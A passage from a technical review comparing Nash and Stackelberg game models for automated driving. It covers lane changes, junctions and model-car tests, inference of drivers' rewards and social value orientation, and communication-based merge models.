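Liniger and Lygeros then change the reward. They add a bonus of 0.5 for being in front at the end of the planning horizon, so the leader has a reason to block an overtake even if blocking slows it down. In their example, the leader can drive straight for a progress reward of 0.88, but the follower then overtakes. If the leader takes a curved path instead, its progress reward is 0.85, but it blocks the follower and earns the bonus.

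| | Reward for progress only | Bonus for being in front |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous moves** | Follower overtakes | Follower overtakes |
| **Front car leads** | Follower overtakes | Leader blocks |

With the bonus, a leader that commits to the curved path gets 1.35 and the follower stays behind. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the leader were sure the follower would stay behind, it could go straight and get 1.38. If it went straight, the follower would overtake. A gain of only 0.03 is therefore enough to rule out blocking in the simultaneous-move game. Liniger and Lygeros say the Nash equilibrium in this example is unique, but their payoffs allow a second one. The follower overtakes in both.

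Neither the bonus nor the order of moves produces blocking on its own, so a comparison that changed both at once and credited the result to the Stackelberg model would be misleading. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) shows how to change only the order of moves. It replaces the cars' optimisation problems with the mathematical conditions that an optimal plan must satisfy. Its Nash and Stackelberg versions differ only in how these conditions enter the problem, which makes switching between them easy.

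### Lane changes in simulation

*Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) compares the two games in a simulated merge and a simulated overtake. In the merge, an automated car must leave a lane that is about to end. It is travelling at 20 metres per second, 2 metres ahead of a slower car in the lane it needs to enter. The slower car can accelerate or brake but not change lanes.

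The automated car's cost has three terms: safety, which depends on gaps and differences in speed; comfort, which depends on acceleration; and travel efficiency, which depends on how far the car is from its target speed. A "normal" driving style weights these terms at 50%, 30% and 20%. An aggressive style gives efficiency 80%, and a conservative one gives safety 70%. In the Stackelberg version, the automated car always leads, and if the other car has several equally good responses, it assumes the one that is worst for itself.

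The merge results for the aggressive and normal styles are as follows:

| | Aggressive, Nash | Aggressive, Stackelberg | Normal, Nash | Normal, Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of lane-change decision (s) | 2.24 | 2.72 | 5.04 | 5.36 |
| Gap at that time (m) | 13.77 | 16.46 | 18.06 | 18.86 |
| Automated car's speed (m/s) | 24.15 | 24.83 | 23.25 | 23.40 |

As leader, the automated car waited slightly longer than in the Nash game and had a larger gap when it decided to move. Driving style made much more difference: changing from aggressive to normal delayed the decision by more than two and a half seconds in both games. With the conservative style, the car dropped behind the other vehicle in both games, but it slowed to 11 metres per second as leader and only to 17 in the Nash game.

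With the normal style, leading reduced the automated car's safety, comfort and efficiency costs by 22%, 20% and 22%. In the overtake, the reductions were 31%, 26% and 27%. (The paper reports a 34% reduction in comfort cost, but its cost values, 191 and 142, give 26%.) The choice of manoeuvre in the overtake was the same in both games. The aggressive and normal cars moved left, and the conservative car stayed in its lane.

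The fall in the leader's costs is not surprising, because a leader can always choose its Nash equilibrium action. If the follower has only one best response to that action, the leader gets the same result as in the equilibrium, so being able to choose a different action cannot leave it worse off. This guarantee applies to a single planned decision, whereas Hang and colleagues measured costs over a whole manoeuvre, but it is still a strong reason to expect an improvement.

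They do not report the other car's costs, so an improvement for the automated car doesn't show that the two cars did better overall. In the braking example, leading lowers the leader's cost by 10% but raises the follower's by 44%.

The comparison may also involve more than the order of moves. Hang and colleagues say that each car in their Nash version minimises its own cost without considering the other's decision. If this means their controller doesn't reach a true Nash equilibrium, some of the reported gain comes from predicting the other car at all.

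### Junctions with several automated cars

A later comparison, *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Hang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), replaces the fixed leader with whichever car has the shorter travel time to the point where two paths cross. All the vehicles are automated. The researchers ran the decision algorithm on a dedicated control computer and tested it with three cars and then five.

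Each car's running cost is

$$J=(1-\kappa)J_{\text{safety}}+\kappa J_{\text{efficiency}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the car's aggressiveness, between 0 and 1. The main safety measure is the minimum time to collision. For cars on crossing paths, this is the difference between their arrival times at the crossing point.

| Pair of cars in the five-car test | Nash (s) | Stackelberg (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars 1 and 2, first setting | 2.53 | 3.93 |
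| Cars 1 and 3, first setting | 2.39 | 2.50 |
| Cars 3 and 4, first setting | 30.39 | 30.39 |
| Cars 1 and 2, second setting | 5.74 | 6.28 |
| Cars 3 and 4, second setting | 18.42 | 19.04 |

The cars behaved similarly in the Stackelberg and simultaneous-move games. The Stackelberg version was at least as safe for every pair, but the only large improvement was for cars 1 and 2 in the first setting. In the three-car test, the followers' speeds barely changed, and most of the difference came from the leader adjusting its speed. In the braking example, by contrast, the leader leaves more of the braking to the follower. A car that reaches the crossing point first can save time and increase the safety margin by speeding up, so the leader's self-interest may be enough to explain the improvement.

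In the three-car test, changing the rewards had far more effect than changing the order of moves, at least for cars 1 and 2. Each car began with an aggressiveness, or weight on efficiency, of 0.5. Their minimum time to collision was 3.71 seconds in the Nash version and 3.82 in the Stackelberg version. When the researchers raised the two weights to 0.8 and 0.9, the Stackelberg figure fell to 0.80 seconds.

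With more than two cars, researchers also have to choose between one game for all the cars and a separate game for each pair. Hang and colleagues use pairs. The thesis *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games* compares both arrangements for both types of game. According to Kataria and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Bateman and colleagues found that Nash games including all the cars may work better than pairwise games when a driver breaks traffic rules, but take longer to compute.

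The choice of leader can affect the group as well as the individual cars, and *Who Plays First?* (2024) treats the order of play as something a regulator should optimise. In the braking example, the total cost is the same whichever car leads. But if car 2's braking counted twice as much in its cost, the total would be about 5.65 with car 1 leading and 5.56 with car 2 leading. The pair would do slightly better if car 2, which is more reluctant to brake, led, but car 1 would do worse.

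### One-tenth-scale cars at a crossing

Kataria and colleagues' study comes closest to changing only the order of moves. Their Stackelberg controller uses the same costs and prediction horizon as the Nash controller described earlier, but the experimenters set a switch that makes each car a leader or a follower. When several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader expects the one that is best for the leader. Hang and colleagues assume the opposite in their lane-change study.

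When the two model cars started from rest in symmetrical positions, both waited indefinitely under the Nash controllers. When one car was assigned to lead and the other to follow, the leader crossed first. In the corresponding computer simulation, averaged over 100 trials, the car under test had a mean speed of 0.151 metres per second with the Nash controller and 0.375 as Stackelberg leader. The cars' centres stayed at least 2.804 metres apart in the Nash case and came within 1.262 metres in the Stackelberg case. Minimum distance is a poor measure of success here, because cars that never cross stay far apart.

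The experimenters also specified which car had priority for the Stackelberg controllers but not for the Nash controllers. They could have given the Nash controllers the same information through Liniger and Lygeros's rule of the road. The standstill may also depend on the solver. The Nash algorithm keeps the first of any equally good combinations it finds. If two crossing orders have equal costs and each car's list of actions begins with braking, each car will choose the combination in which it gives way.

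The experimenters also tested the cars with both as leaders and with both as followers. On the track, the two leaders collided and the two followers both waited, as in the merge table. Kataria and colleagues report that the two leaders resolved the conflict safely in simulation, and attribute the collision on the track to errors in estimating position and speed. But in the simulation, the cars' centres came within 0.023 metres of each other, which is much less than the length of a one-tenth-scale car, so they would have collided there as well.

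The Stackelberg leader did not always go first. In one test, the other car held its speed and ignored the car under test, which gave way with either the Nash or the Stackelberg controller because the predicted collision penalty was too high. The roles had more effect when the other car approached quickly and then braked. The car under test stayed stopped with the Nash controller or as a Stackelberg follower, but as leader it went once the crossing was clear.

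### What the opponents assume

The other cars in these comparisons were also models. Hang and colleagues gave the neighbouring car in the merge a cost function much like the automated car's, and every vehicle at their junction was automated. In Kataria and colleagues' tests, the other car ran a game-theoretic controller or followed a script. The results can show how a controller performs against these opponents, but not whether people drive like Stackelberg followers or Nash players.

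A different model of the opponent could change which controller does better. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) presents a motorway simulator for testing controllers, in which drivers reason only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 driver reacts to the car in front without considering what anyone else will do. A level-1 driver assumes that the others are level-0, and a level-2 driver assumes that they are level-1. These drivers don't necessarily make a best response to the automated car's actual plan, so the other car might not make room for a leader that counts on such a response.

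## How does the assumed communication change the rewards inferred from driving?

The models so far start from the drivers' rewards and predict how they will drive. Engineers often have to do the reverse, because they can record how people drive but not what those people want. To infer the rewards, they have to assume what each driver could see or had agreed to, and different assumptions give different rewards for the same recording.

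### Inferring one driver's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would make the recorded driving the best choice. Suppose a driver approaches a stationary obstacle and wants to leave a gap of 3. She brakes by $a$, so the gap falls short by $r=3-a$, and her reward is $-(a^2+kr^2)$, where $k$ is how much she cares about the gap. This reward is highest when $a=kr$. If she brakes by 1, the shortfall is 2, and an analyst infers that $k=0.5$. If she brakes by 1.5, the analyst infers that $k=1$.

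Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, credit the control theorist Rudolf Kalman with first studying this kind of problem. Kalman's version assumed that the controller was optimal, which people are not. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that a driver may choose any trajectory but is exponentially more likely to choose one with a lower cost. It starts with a guess at the weights $\mathbf{w}$, predicts the average features of the driving $\bar{\boldsymbol{\phi}}$ (such as how hard the driver brakes), and corrects the weights in steps of size $\eta$:

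$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}-\eta\,\big(\bar{\boldsymbol{\phi}}_{\text{recorded}}-\bar{\boldsymbol{\phi}}_{\text{predicted}}\big).$$

If people brake harder than the model predicts, the method lowers the cost of braking and predicts again. It stops when the averages match.

### Adding a second driver

When the other car also has a driver, the recording shows two people responding to each other. An inverse game looks for rewards under which the observed behaviour of both would be an equilibrium. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, write it as

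$$\max_{\theta,\,\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{u}}\ p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\quad\text{subject to } (\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\text{ being an equilibrium under rewards }\theta,$$

with the further requirement that the motion is physically possible. Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the recording, which may be noisy or incomplete, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are the cars' true motion and inputs, and $\theta$ holds the weights in both drivers' rewards. The method looks for the weights whose equilibrium best matches the recording.

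The order of moves enters through the word "equilibrium". In practice, solvers replace it with the conditions that hold when no driver can gain from a small change of plan. For the merge, these are:

| Assumed game | Condition for the merging car | Condition for the lane car |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, open-loop | $\frac{\partial R_M}{\partial\mathbf{u}_M}=0$ | $\frac{\partial R_L}{\partial\mathbf{u}_L}=0$ |
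| Merging car leads | $\frac{\partial R_M}{\partial\mathbf{u}_M}+\frac{\partial R_M}{\partial\mathbf{u}_L}\frac{\partial\mathbf{u}_L^*}{\partial\mathbf{u}_M}=0$ | $\frac{\partial R_L}{\partial\mathbf{u}_L}=0$ |
| Team | $\frac{\partial(\alpha R_M+(1-\alpha)R_L)}{\partial\mathbf{u}_M}=0$ | $\frac{\partial(\alpha R_M+(1-\alpha)R_L)}{\partial\mathbf{u}_L}=0$ |

If the drivers use feedback strategies, the simultaneous-move conditions also include an influence term.

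The analyst has to choose a model of how the players interact before inferring their rewards. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) provides separate methods for cooperative players, open-loop Nash players and feedback Nash players.

Peters and colleagues show that in the open-loop case, if the recording is perfect and each reward is a weighted sum, the conditions for the two drivers separate. The analyst can then find each driver's weights separately, taking the other car's recorded path as given. This amounts to treating the other car as a moving obstacle, so an open-loop inverse game adds nothing to single-driver inference unless some data are noisy or missing.

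### Inverting the braking example

When car 1 led in the earlier braking example, it braked by $a=0.6$ and car 2 braked by $b=1.2$, leaving the required gap of 3 short by $r=1.2$. Now suppose an analyst sees only these numbers and wants to find the weights $k_1$ and $k_2$, both of which are really 1, in

$$C_1=a^2+k_1r^2,\qquad C_2=b^2+k_2r^2.$$

If the analyst assumes simultaneous moves, each driver in the model brakes until $a=k_1r$ and $b=k_2r$. This gives $k_1=0.6/1.2=0.5$ and $k_2=1.2/1.2=1$, so car 1's driver seems to care half as much about the gap as car 2's.

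If the analyst correctly assumes that car 1 led, car 2's condition is unchanged and $k_2$ is still 1. But as leader, car 1 closes the gap by only half a unit for each unit it brakes, so its condition becomes $a=k_1r/2$, which gives $k_1=1$. The drivers care equally about the gap, and car 1 braked less because it moved first.

An analyst who assumes teamwork fits a single cost function of the form $c_1a^2+c_2b^2+Kr^2$. This function is lowest when $c_1a=c_2b=Kr$, so $c_1$ must be twice $c_2$. The penalty for braking seems to be twice as large for car 1, perhaps because it is a heavy lorry, so the team has it brake less.

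| Assumption | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|
| Car 1 led (true) | Equal weights on the gap |
| Simultaneous moves | Car 1 weighs the gap half as much as car 2 |
| Team | Braking costs car 1 twice as much as car 2 |
| Car 2 led | Car 1 weighs the gap one third as much as car 2 |

Assuming the wrong leader gives the weights in the last row, 0.5 and 1.5. In this example, that mistake distorts the comparison between the drivers more than assuming no leader does.

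All four sets of rewards reproduce the recording exactly, and checking them on new data may not expose the wrong ones. If the cars need a gap of $G$ instead of 3 and car 1 still leads, the true braking is $0.2G$ for car 1 and $0.4G$ for car 2. The simultaneous fit predicts the same values, so an analyst could test it on hundreds of encounters with different gaps and find no error.

The simultaneous fit fails when car 2 leads. Car 1 then brakes by 1.2 and car 2 by 0.6, but the fit still predicts 0.6 and 1.2 because it ignores who moves first. If car 1 is automated and brakes by 0.6, following the fit, while car 2 brakes by 0.6 as leader, the gap falls short by 1.8 instead of 1.2.

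The simultaneous and team fits are harder to tell apart. Multiplying all of a driver's costs by 2 doesn't change what that driver does, so the simultaneous fit could equally give car 1 the cost $2a^2+r^2$ and car 2 the cost $b^2+r^2$. This game has the potential function $2a^2+b^2+r^2$, which is the cost the team fit minimises. The two fits therefore predict the same braking for every gap size.

### Noisy and incomplete recordings

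Peters and colleagues tested their open-loop method on simulated cars that had to reach their destinations without colliding. Each driver's cost was a weighted sum of five terms: distance from the destination near the end of the path, closeness to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. The researchers chose the weights, computed an equilibrium, added noise to the resulting 25-second paths and used the method to recover the weights. They generated 880 recordings, 40 at each of 22 noise levels. They tested the method with each car's position, heading and speed, and again without the speed.

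They compared it with a method that first smooths the recording to estimate the cars' states and inputs, then fits each driver's weights separately. Both methods recovered the true weights from noiseless data, but the older method deteriorated quickly as the noise increased. In 104 of the 880 cases, or 218 when the recording left out speeds, it produced weights for which the researchers couldn't solve the resulting game. The new method had no such failures. It takes longer to run, but it is more accurate because it estimates the paths and the weights together, so the equilibrium conditions help fill in what the sensors missed.

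The original version, *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021), worked only on completed encounters. The 2023 version can also infer weights while the cars are still moving, and one of its tests shows how an incorrect assumption can distort the inferred reward. A simulated driver turns left early to avoid a conflict later on. The older method assumes that the game ends at the last observation, so it can't attribute the turn to anything that happens afterward. It infers that the driver has an extreme dislike of being near other cars and predicts that the two cars will quickly drive apart. The new method extends the game past the last observation and infers only a modest dislike from the same turn. After observing 5 time steps, it predicted the cars' paths better than the older method did after 15.

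The simulated drivers were playing an open-loop Nash game, as the method assumes, so these tests evaluate its estimation but not its assumption about information.

### Fitting the wrong game

Few studies seem to have deliberately fitted the wrong order of moves to driving data. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, but changed what the drivers can see instead of who moves first. They simulated drivers with feedback strategies, then fitted the data with both their own feedback method and the open-loop method from 2021.

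In the main example, car 1 wants to guide car 2 into a particular lane, and car 2 wants to stay in line with car 1 at a set speed. Car 1's true reward gives no weight to its own lane. With feedback strategies, car 1 steers because it knows car 2 will follow. An open-loop driver treats car 2's path as fixed, so it has no reason to steer to influence car 2. Under the example's cost functions, the only other reason for car 1 to steer is a preference about its own lane position. An open-loop model can therefore fit car 1's attempt to influence car 2 only by wrongly attributing that preference to car 1.

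Li and colleagues generated 10 recordings at each of 10 noise levels. In the harder version, the recordings lacked the speeds and 9 of the 40 time steps, as if something had blocked the view. The feedback method predicted the cars' paths more accurately than the open-loop method, including from starting positions that were not in the data. The drivers in this test always used feedback strategies, so the results don't show how the feedback method would perform on open-loop drivers.

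Mehr and colleagues measure a similar mistake. Their players are noisily rational, and each knows how the others tend to behave but not their current actions. The researchers extend the maximum-entropy update to this game by adjusting one player's weights at a time and recomputing everyone's behaviour after each adjustment. They compare this method with single-agent inference that treats the other players as obstacles.

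The training data were 200 simulated trajectories of agents crossing each other's paths. The researchers then placed the agents in new starting positions and measured how far the behaviour under the inferred rewards differed from the behaviour under the true ones. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In one test with two agents, the divergence in how closely the first agent kept to its intended path was 0.054 for the game method and 1.701 for the obstacle method. For closeness to the other agent, the figures were 0.044 and 1.766. In one of the two tests with three agents, however, the obstacle method matched all three agents' control effort more closely. The obstacle method also had to work on shorter sections of each trajectory to keep the computation manageable, which may account for some of its errors.

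Mehr and colleagues then used recordings of 87 merges at one motorway on-ramp in China. They assumed that the merging driver and the driver behind were the players in the game, and treated the car ahead as an obstacle. They also fitted the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula that contains no game, to the same merges.

| | Recorded | Game | Car-following formula | Obstacle method |
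|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car's speed (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Following car's speed (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Merging car to car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Merging car to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The game method predicted the cars' positions better than the obstacle method, but only about as well as the car-following formula. It also gave the least accurate distance between the merging car and the one behind, the two cars modelled as players. Traffic was moving at only about 3 metres per second, which probably suits a car-following formula. The researchers had no true weights for real drivers to compare against, so they could check only the predictions. Good predictions do not guarantee that the inferred rewards are right, as the braking example shows.

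### Is a driver who gives way being kind?

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology that traffic researchers express as the angle $\theta$ in the mixed reward introduced earlier, $U_i=\cos\theta\,R_i+\sin\theta\,R_j$. A selfish driver is at 0°, and a driver at a negative angle is competitive, gaining when the other driver's reward falls. Some engineers use the angle to design automated cars rather than to describe people. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) holds that the best setting for traffic as a whole is between pure selfishness and pure altruism.

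Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), infer the angle $\theta$ from how people drive. This is an inverse game in which $\theta$ is the main unknown. An analyst can solve the game for different angles and favour those whose predicted paths match the observed ones. The paper's model finds a Nash equilibrium and updates its estimates of $\theta$ while the cars are moving, so an automated car can use them to plan.

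The team reported in a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International that including the angle reduced prediction errors by 25%, based on 92 merges by human drivers. They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane.

Including the angle clearly helped to predict these merges, but it is less certain that the angle measures how much drivers care about each other. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives the example of a motorway driver who slows down to let another car merge, and adds social value orientation because a purely personal reward doesn't represent cooperation. However, a selfish driver may also slow down, because in the merge table, if the merging car has already committed to going, the lane driver gets 1 by yielding and −10 by going.

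Suppose an analyst sees the lane driver yield and wrongly assumes that the lane driver chose first. A selfish leader would have gone and received 3. To explain the decision to yield, the analyst needs an angle at which yielding is at least as good:

$$\cos\theta\cdot 1+\sin\theta\cdot 4\ \ge\ \cos\theta\cdot 3+\sin\theta\cdot 1.$$

This requires $\tan\theta\ge 2/3$, or an angle of at least 34°. The analyst concludes that the driver is considerate, although the driver only avoided a crash. If the analyst correctly assumes that the merging car had committed, any angle from about −38° up to 90° would explain the same decision, so the analyst can infer very little about the driver's character from a single yield.

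The braking example shows the same effect for both drivers. In the recording of 0.6 and 1.2, both drivers were selfish and cared equally about the gap. Suppose the analyst knows this much about their personal costs and uses the angle to explain why they braked differently. With simultaneous moves, car 1 brakes until $a=r(1+\tan\theta_1)$, so $\tan\theta_1=-0.5$. The other angles follow from the same kind of calculation:

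| Assumed order | Car 1's angle | Car 2's angle |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 leads (true) | 0° | 0° |
| Simultaneous | −27° | 0° |
| Car 2 leads | −27° | 22° |

If the analyst assumes that car 2 led, its driver appears altruistic. The analyst expects a selfish leader to leave more of the braking to the other car, and so interprets car 2's extra braking as altruism. If the analyst assumes simultaneous moves, neither driver appears altruistic, but the true leader appears competitive.

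This second error could affect Schwarting and colleagues' finding about merging drivers, since their model uses a Nash equilibrium. If merging drivers often commit first and the drivers in the lane respond, a simultaneous-move model could make the merging drivers look more competitive even if both groups were equally selfish. The 25% improvement doesn't rule this out, because the angle could improve predictions by acting as a proxy for the order of moves. But the reported results don't show that this happened, and merging drivers may be more determined because they are running out of road.

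Psychologists developed social value orientation using experimental games, so researchers could measure a driver's angle separately in one of those games and compare it with the angle inferred from their driving. If the two angles differed mainly in encounters where one driver had clearly committed first, the assumed order of moves would be a likely cause.

### Rewards that the recordings cannot distinguish

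Even when the analyst assumes the right game, several sets of rewards may explain the data equally well. The simplest reason is that doubling all of a driver's costs leaves their behaviour unchanged. In one worked example, Peters and colleagues therefore fix the scale by requiring the weights to add up to 1. They also keep every weight above zero, because a driver who cares about nothing would be consistent with any recording.

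Scale matters more for social value orientation, which compares one driver's reward with another's. When the analyst assumed that car 2 led, car 2's inferred angle was 22°. Using units half as large for car 1's costs would have doubled those costs and reduced the angle to 11°, even with the same driving. An inferred angle is therefore meaningful only alongside an assumption about how to compare the two drivers' rewards.

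Noise creates a similar problem. In a noisily rational model, $\beta$ sets how reliably a driver avoids costly actions. Doubling the driver's costs and halving $\beta$ leaves the probability of every action unchanged. A driver who brakes inconsistently may be careless, or may not care much whether they brake. Mehr and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for everyone.

Li and colleagues prove that fixing the scale isn't always enough. In their example, two players adjust one shared quantity, $x$, which could represent how far the gap between two cars is from the ideal. Player 1's cost at each step is $\tfrac12(Q_1x^2+u_1^2)$ and player 2's is $\tfrac12(Q_2x^2+2u_2^2)$. The weights $(Q_1,Q_2)=(1,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ produce the same values of $x$ from every starting point.

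Dividing each player's weight on $x$ by their weight on effort shows why. The first pair becomes $(1,\tfrac12)$ and the second becomes $(\tfrac12,1)$, so the two players have swapped preferences. At the last step, player 1 removes 40% of the error and player 2 removes 20% under the first pair. These shares are reversed under the second pair, so the total is the same. To tell which driver cares more about the gap, an analyst has to record each car's braking as well as the gap itself. Li and colleagues suggest adding a preference for small weights to the fit, which reduces the number of solutions. This gives the analyst an answer but adds no evidence about which driver has which preferences.

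Additional recordings help only if they include situations in which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. The table shows how hard car 1 would brake under three explanations of the original recording:

| Situation | Car 1 led, equal weights | Simultaneous, car 1 cares half as much about the gap | Simultaneous, car 1 is competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
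| Required gap doubles to 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Car 1 approaches a stationary obstacle | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gap matters ten times as much to both | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Car 2 leads | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Observing the driver near a stationary obstacle reveals how much they care about the gap when there is nobody to influence or compete with. This can't distinguish leadership from competitiveness, but observing the same drivers when the stakes are higher, such as on a wet road, can. The analyst doesn't need to know how much the stakes have risen, because under both simultaneous explanations car 1 brakes half as hard as car 2 however much they rise, provided they rise equally for both. If car 1 leads, its braking drops from half of car 2's to about an eleventh in this example.

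The analyst can't use these observations to distinguish the simultaneous explanation in the second column from the team one, unless they also know how much each driver contributes to the team's concern for the gap. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs a case in which one driver can help the other in a way that leaves them worse off, like the earlier move to an outer lane, which only a team member would make.

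An automated car can also create informative situations instead of waiting for them. The probing planner of Sadigh and colleagues, described earlier, does this to learn about a driver's style or attention. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), a leader chooses actions according to their Fisher information, which measures how much the follower's response would reveal about the follower's unknown costs. One version chooses actions only for this information, while another weighs it against the action's cost to the leader.

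In simulations of a general Stackelberg game, not specific to cars, *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) found that a leader who made no effort to gain information still had a high inference error after 30 periods. Giving more weight to information reduced the error by several orders of magnitude. But a leader who learns during the game may have to reconsider its plan. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) studies when a Stackelberg solution remains optimal as the leader updates its beliefs about the follower.

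These active methods still assume that the other player is a follower. In the braking example, if car 1 tests the other driver by braking by 1 instead of 0.6, a follower who cares equally about the gap eases off from 1.2 to 1. A driver who chose without seeing the change still brakes by 1.2. A planner that assumes it is leading would infer from this that the driver cares 1.5 times as much about the gap as they really do.

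## What changes when signals are put into the model?

In most of the games so far, the drivers send each other no messages. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, the journal version of the paper discussed earlier, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) argue that messages would be redundant in a standard game. Each player knows at least part of the other's reward and can therefore work out what the other will do from the current state of the road. A driver observes the other car's position and speed only to establish that state, so what the car did two seconds ago doesn't matter.

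This fairly describes a planner that knows both rewards and expects a single outcome. But knowing every payoff in the merge table doesn't settle who goes first, whereas a wave from the lane driver could. Some planners also don't assume that the rewards are known. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 planner of Sadigh and colleagues and the model of Schwarting and colleagues learn about the other driver from recent behaviour, but object that these methods estimate only part of the reward and don't treat the behaviour as intentional communication.

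### Plan, belief and risk

In Siebinga and colleagues' alternative, neither driver needs to know anything about the other's reward. Each simulated driver starts with a plan for the next four seconds, which minimises

$$\sum_n (v_n-v^d)^2+a_n^2,$$

where $v_n$ is the car's speed at step $n$, $v^d$ is its desired speed and $a_n$ is its acceleration input. The plan keeps the car near its desired speed without much accelerating or braking. It has no term for safety, because the driver checks safety separately.

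The driver also has a belief about where the other car will be at each of 16 moments over the same four seconds. Each belief is a normal distribution, centred at first on the position the car would reach at constant speed and wide enough to allow for hard braking or acceleration. If the other car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the initial belief about its position in four seconds is centred 40 metres ahead of where it is now, with a standard deviation of about 6.7 metres.

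The two cars communicate only through their motion. A driver doesn't choose a movement in order to send a message, but simply carries out the next step of the plan, and the other driver sees the resulting speed $v$. The other driver then revises each belief using Bayes' rule, which combines an existing belief with how likely the new observation would be under each possibility. If the belief about the car's position in $t$ seconds had mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the new values are

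$$\mu_1=\frac{\mu_0\sigma^2+v\,\sigma_0^2/t}{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2/t^2},\qquad \sigma_1^2=\frac{\sigma^2\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2/t^2}.$$

Here a larger $\sigma$ means the current speed predicts the later position less precisely. It equals $t/6$ metres per second, based on a comfortable acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. If the other car slows from 10 to 9.9 metres per second, the centre of the belief about its position four seconds later moves from 40 metres to about 39.7, and the standard deviation falls from 6.7 metres to about 2.5.

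For each of the 16 moments, the driver then estimates the probability that the other car will be close enough to collide. The highest of these probabilities is the perceived risk. While this risk stays below the driver's upper threshold, the driver keeps to the plan, even if a better one exists. This idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often settle for a good enough solution instead of searching for the best one.

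If the risk rises above the threshold, the driver looks for a new plan that is safe enough, starting from the old one. A driver who is already braking first tries braking harder and considers accelerating only if that fails. The driver also replans when the risk falls below a second, lower threshold, because otherwise a car that had slowed to avoid a collision might keep crawling along an empty road.

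In this model, the driver who tolerates less risk reacts first. The other driver sees the risk fall and may not have to react at all. Neither driver is assigned to lead, and they don't look for an equilibrium.

### Four simulated merges

Siebinga and colleagues tested the model on two cars whose roads meet 50 metres ahead:

| Scenario | Starting conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left car at 10 m/s and right car at 9 m/s; at these speeds they would miss each other by 0.2 m | Left car speeds up slightly and goes first |
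| B | As in A, but the right car starts 1.2 m further forward, so they are on a collision course | Both brake, then the left car speeds up after about a second and goes first |
| C | Equal speeds, but the right driver has higher thresholds (0.3 and 0.6, against 0.2 and 0.4) | Right car goes first |
| D | As in C, but the left driver's lower threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.2 | Left car goes first |

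The cars never collided. In scenario A, they widened a gap that most people would find alarming, although the plan's cost function doesn't reward keeping a gap. They did so because the driver was uncertain about the other car. The wider gap was still small by human standards, with the first car 6.4 metres ahead, measured from front to front, when the second reached the merge point. Siebinga and colleagues cite a study of three Dutch motorway locations where the average distances were between 12.6 and 36.1 metres.

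Scenario D is more worrying because a small change to one threshold reversed the order of the cars, and the more cautious driver went first. This driver replanned more often, one of the searches failed, and the model then switched from braking to accelerating. Siebinga and colleagues warn that a different numerical solver could have the same effect. Game solvers can be similarly sensitive to their starting guess.

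The belief update has a flaw that matters in a model of communication, because it makes the simulated driver more certain after every observation, even one that contradicts what the driver believed. Someone who sees another car brake, accelerate and brake again should become less sure what it will do next.

The case study is also simple in other ways. The drivers observe position and speed perfectly and have no indicators or headlights, so they receive the same information as the drivers in many games, but they treat it as evidence of a plan. Unlike people, the model always behaves the same way from the same starting point, and its authors compared it with human drivers only in later work.

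### Games with hidden information

In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (2024), Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling reply to Siebinga and colleagues, arguing that signals fit naturally into games between self-interested players who don't know everything about each other. The drivers in their model don't need the shared safety goal that Siebinga and colleagues assume, so the model avoids the objections to treating the cars as a team.

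A game with hidden information of this kind is called a Bayesian game. The standard way to set one up, the Harsanyi transformation, treats each player's hidden characteristics as the result of a random draw before the game begins. Players see their own draw but know only the probabilities for everyone else's.

Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar applied this idea to lane changes in 2015. Yoo and Langari credit them with bringing incomplete information into the lane-changing game, whereas Kita's original merging game assumed that the players had perfect information. According to Kang and Rakha's *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020), the 2015 model covers both mandatory lane changes, such as leaving a lane that is about to end, and discretionary ones, such as moving to a faster lane. It is set in a connected environment, where vehicles can exchange information by radio. Without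 a radio link, the driver in the target lane has to guess how badly the other driver needs to move over, but a connected car can transmit this information.

The merge table shows what such a message could be worth. Suppose some merging drivers are too close to the end of their lane to stop and will merge whatever the lane driver does, while the rest will wait. The lane driver knows only how common each kind is.

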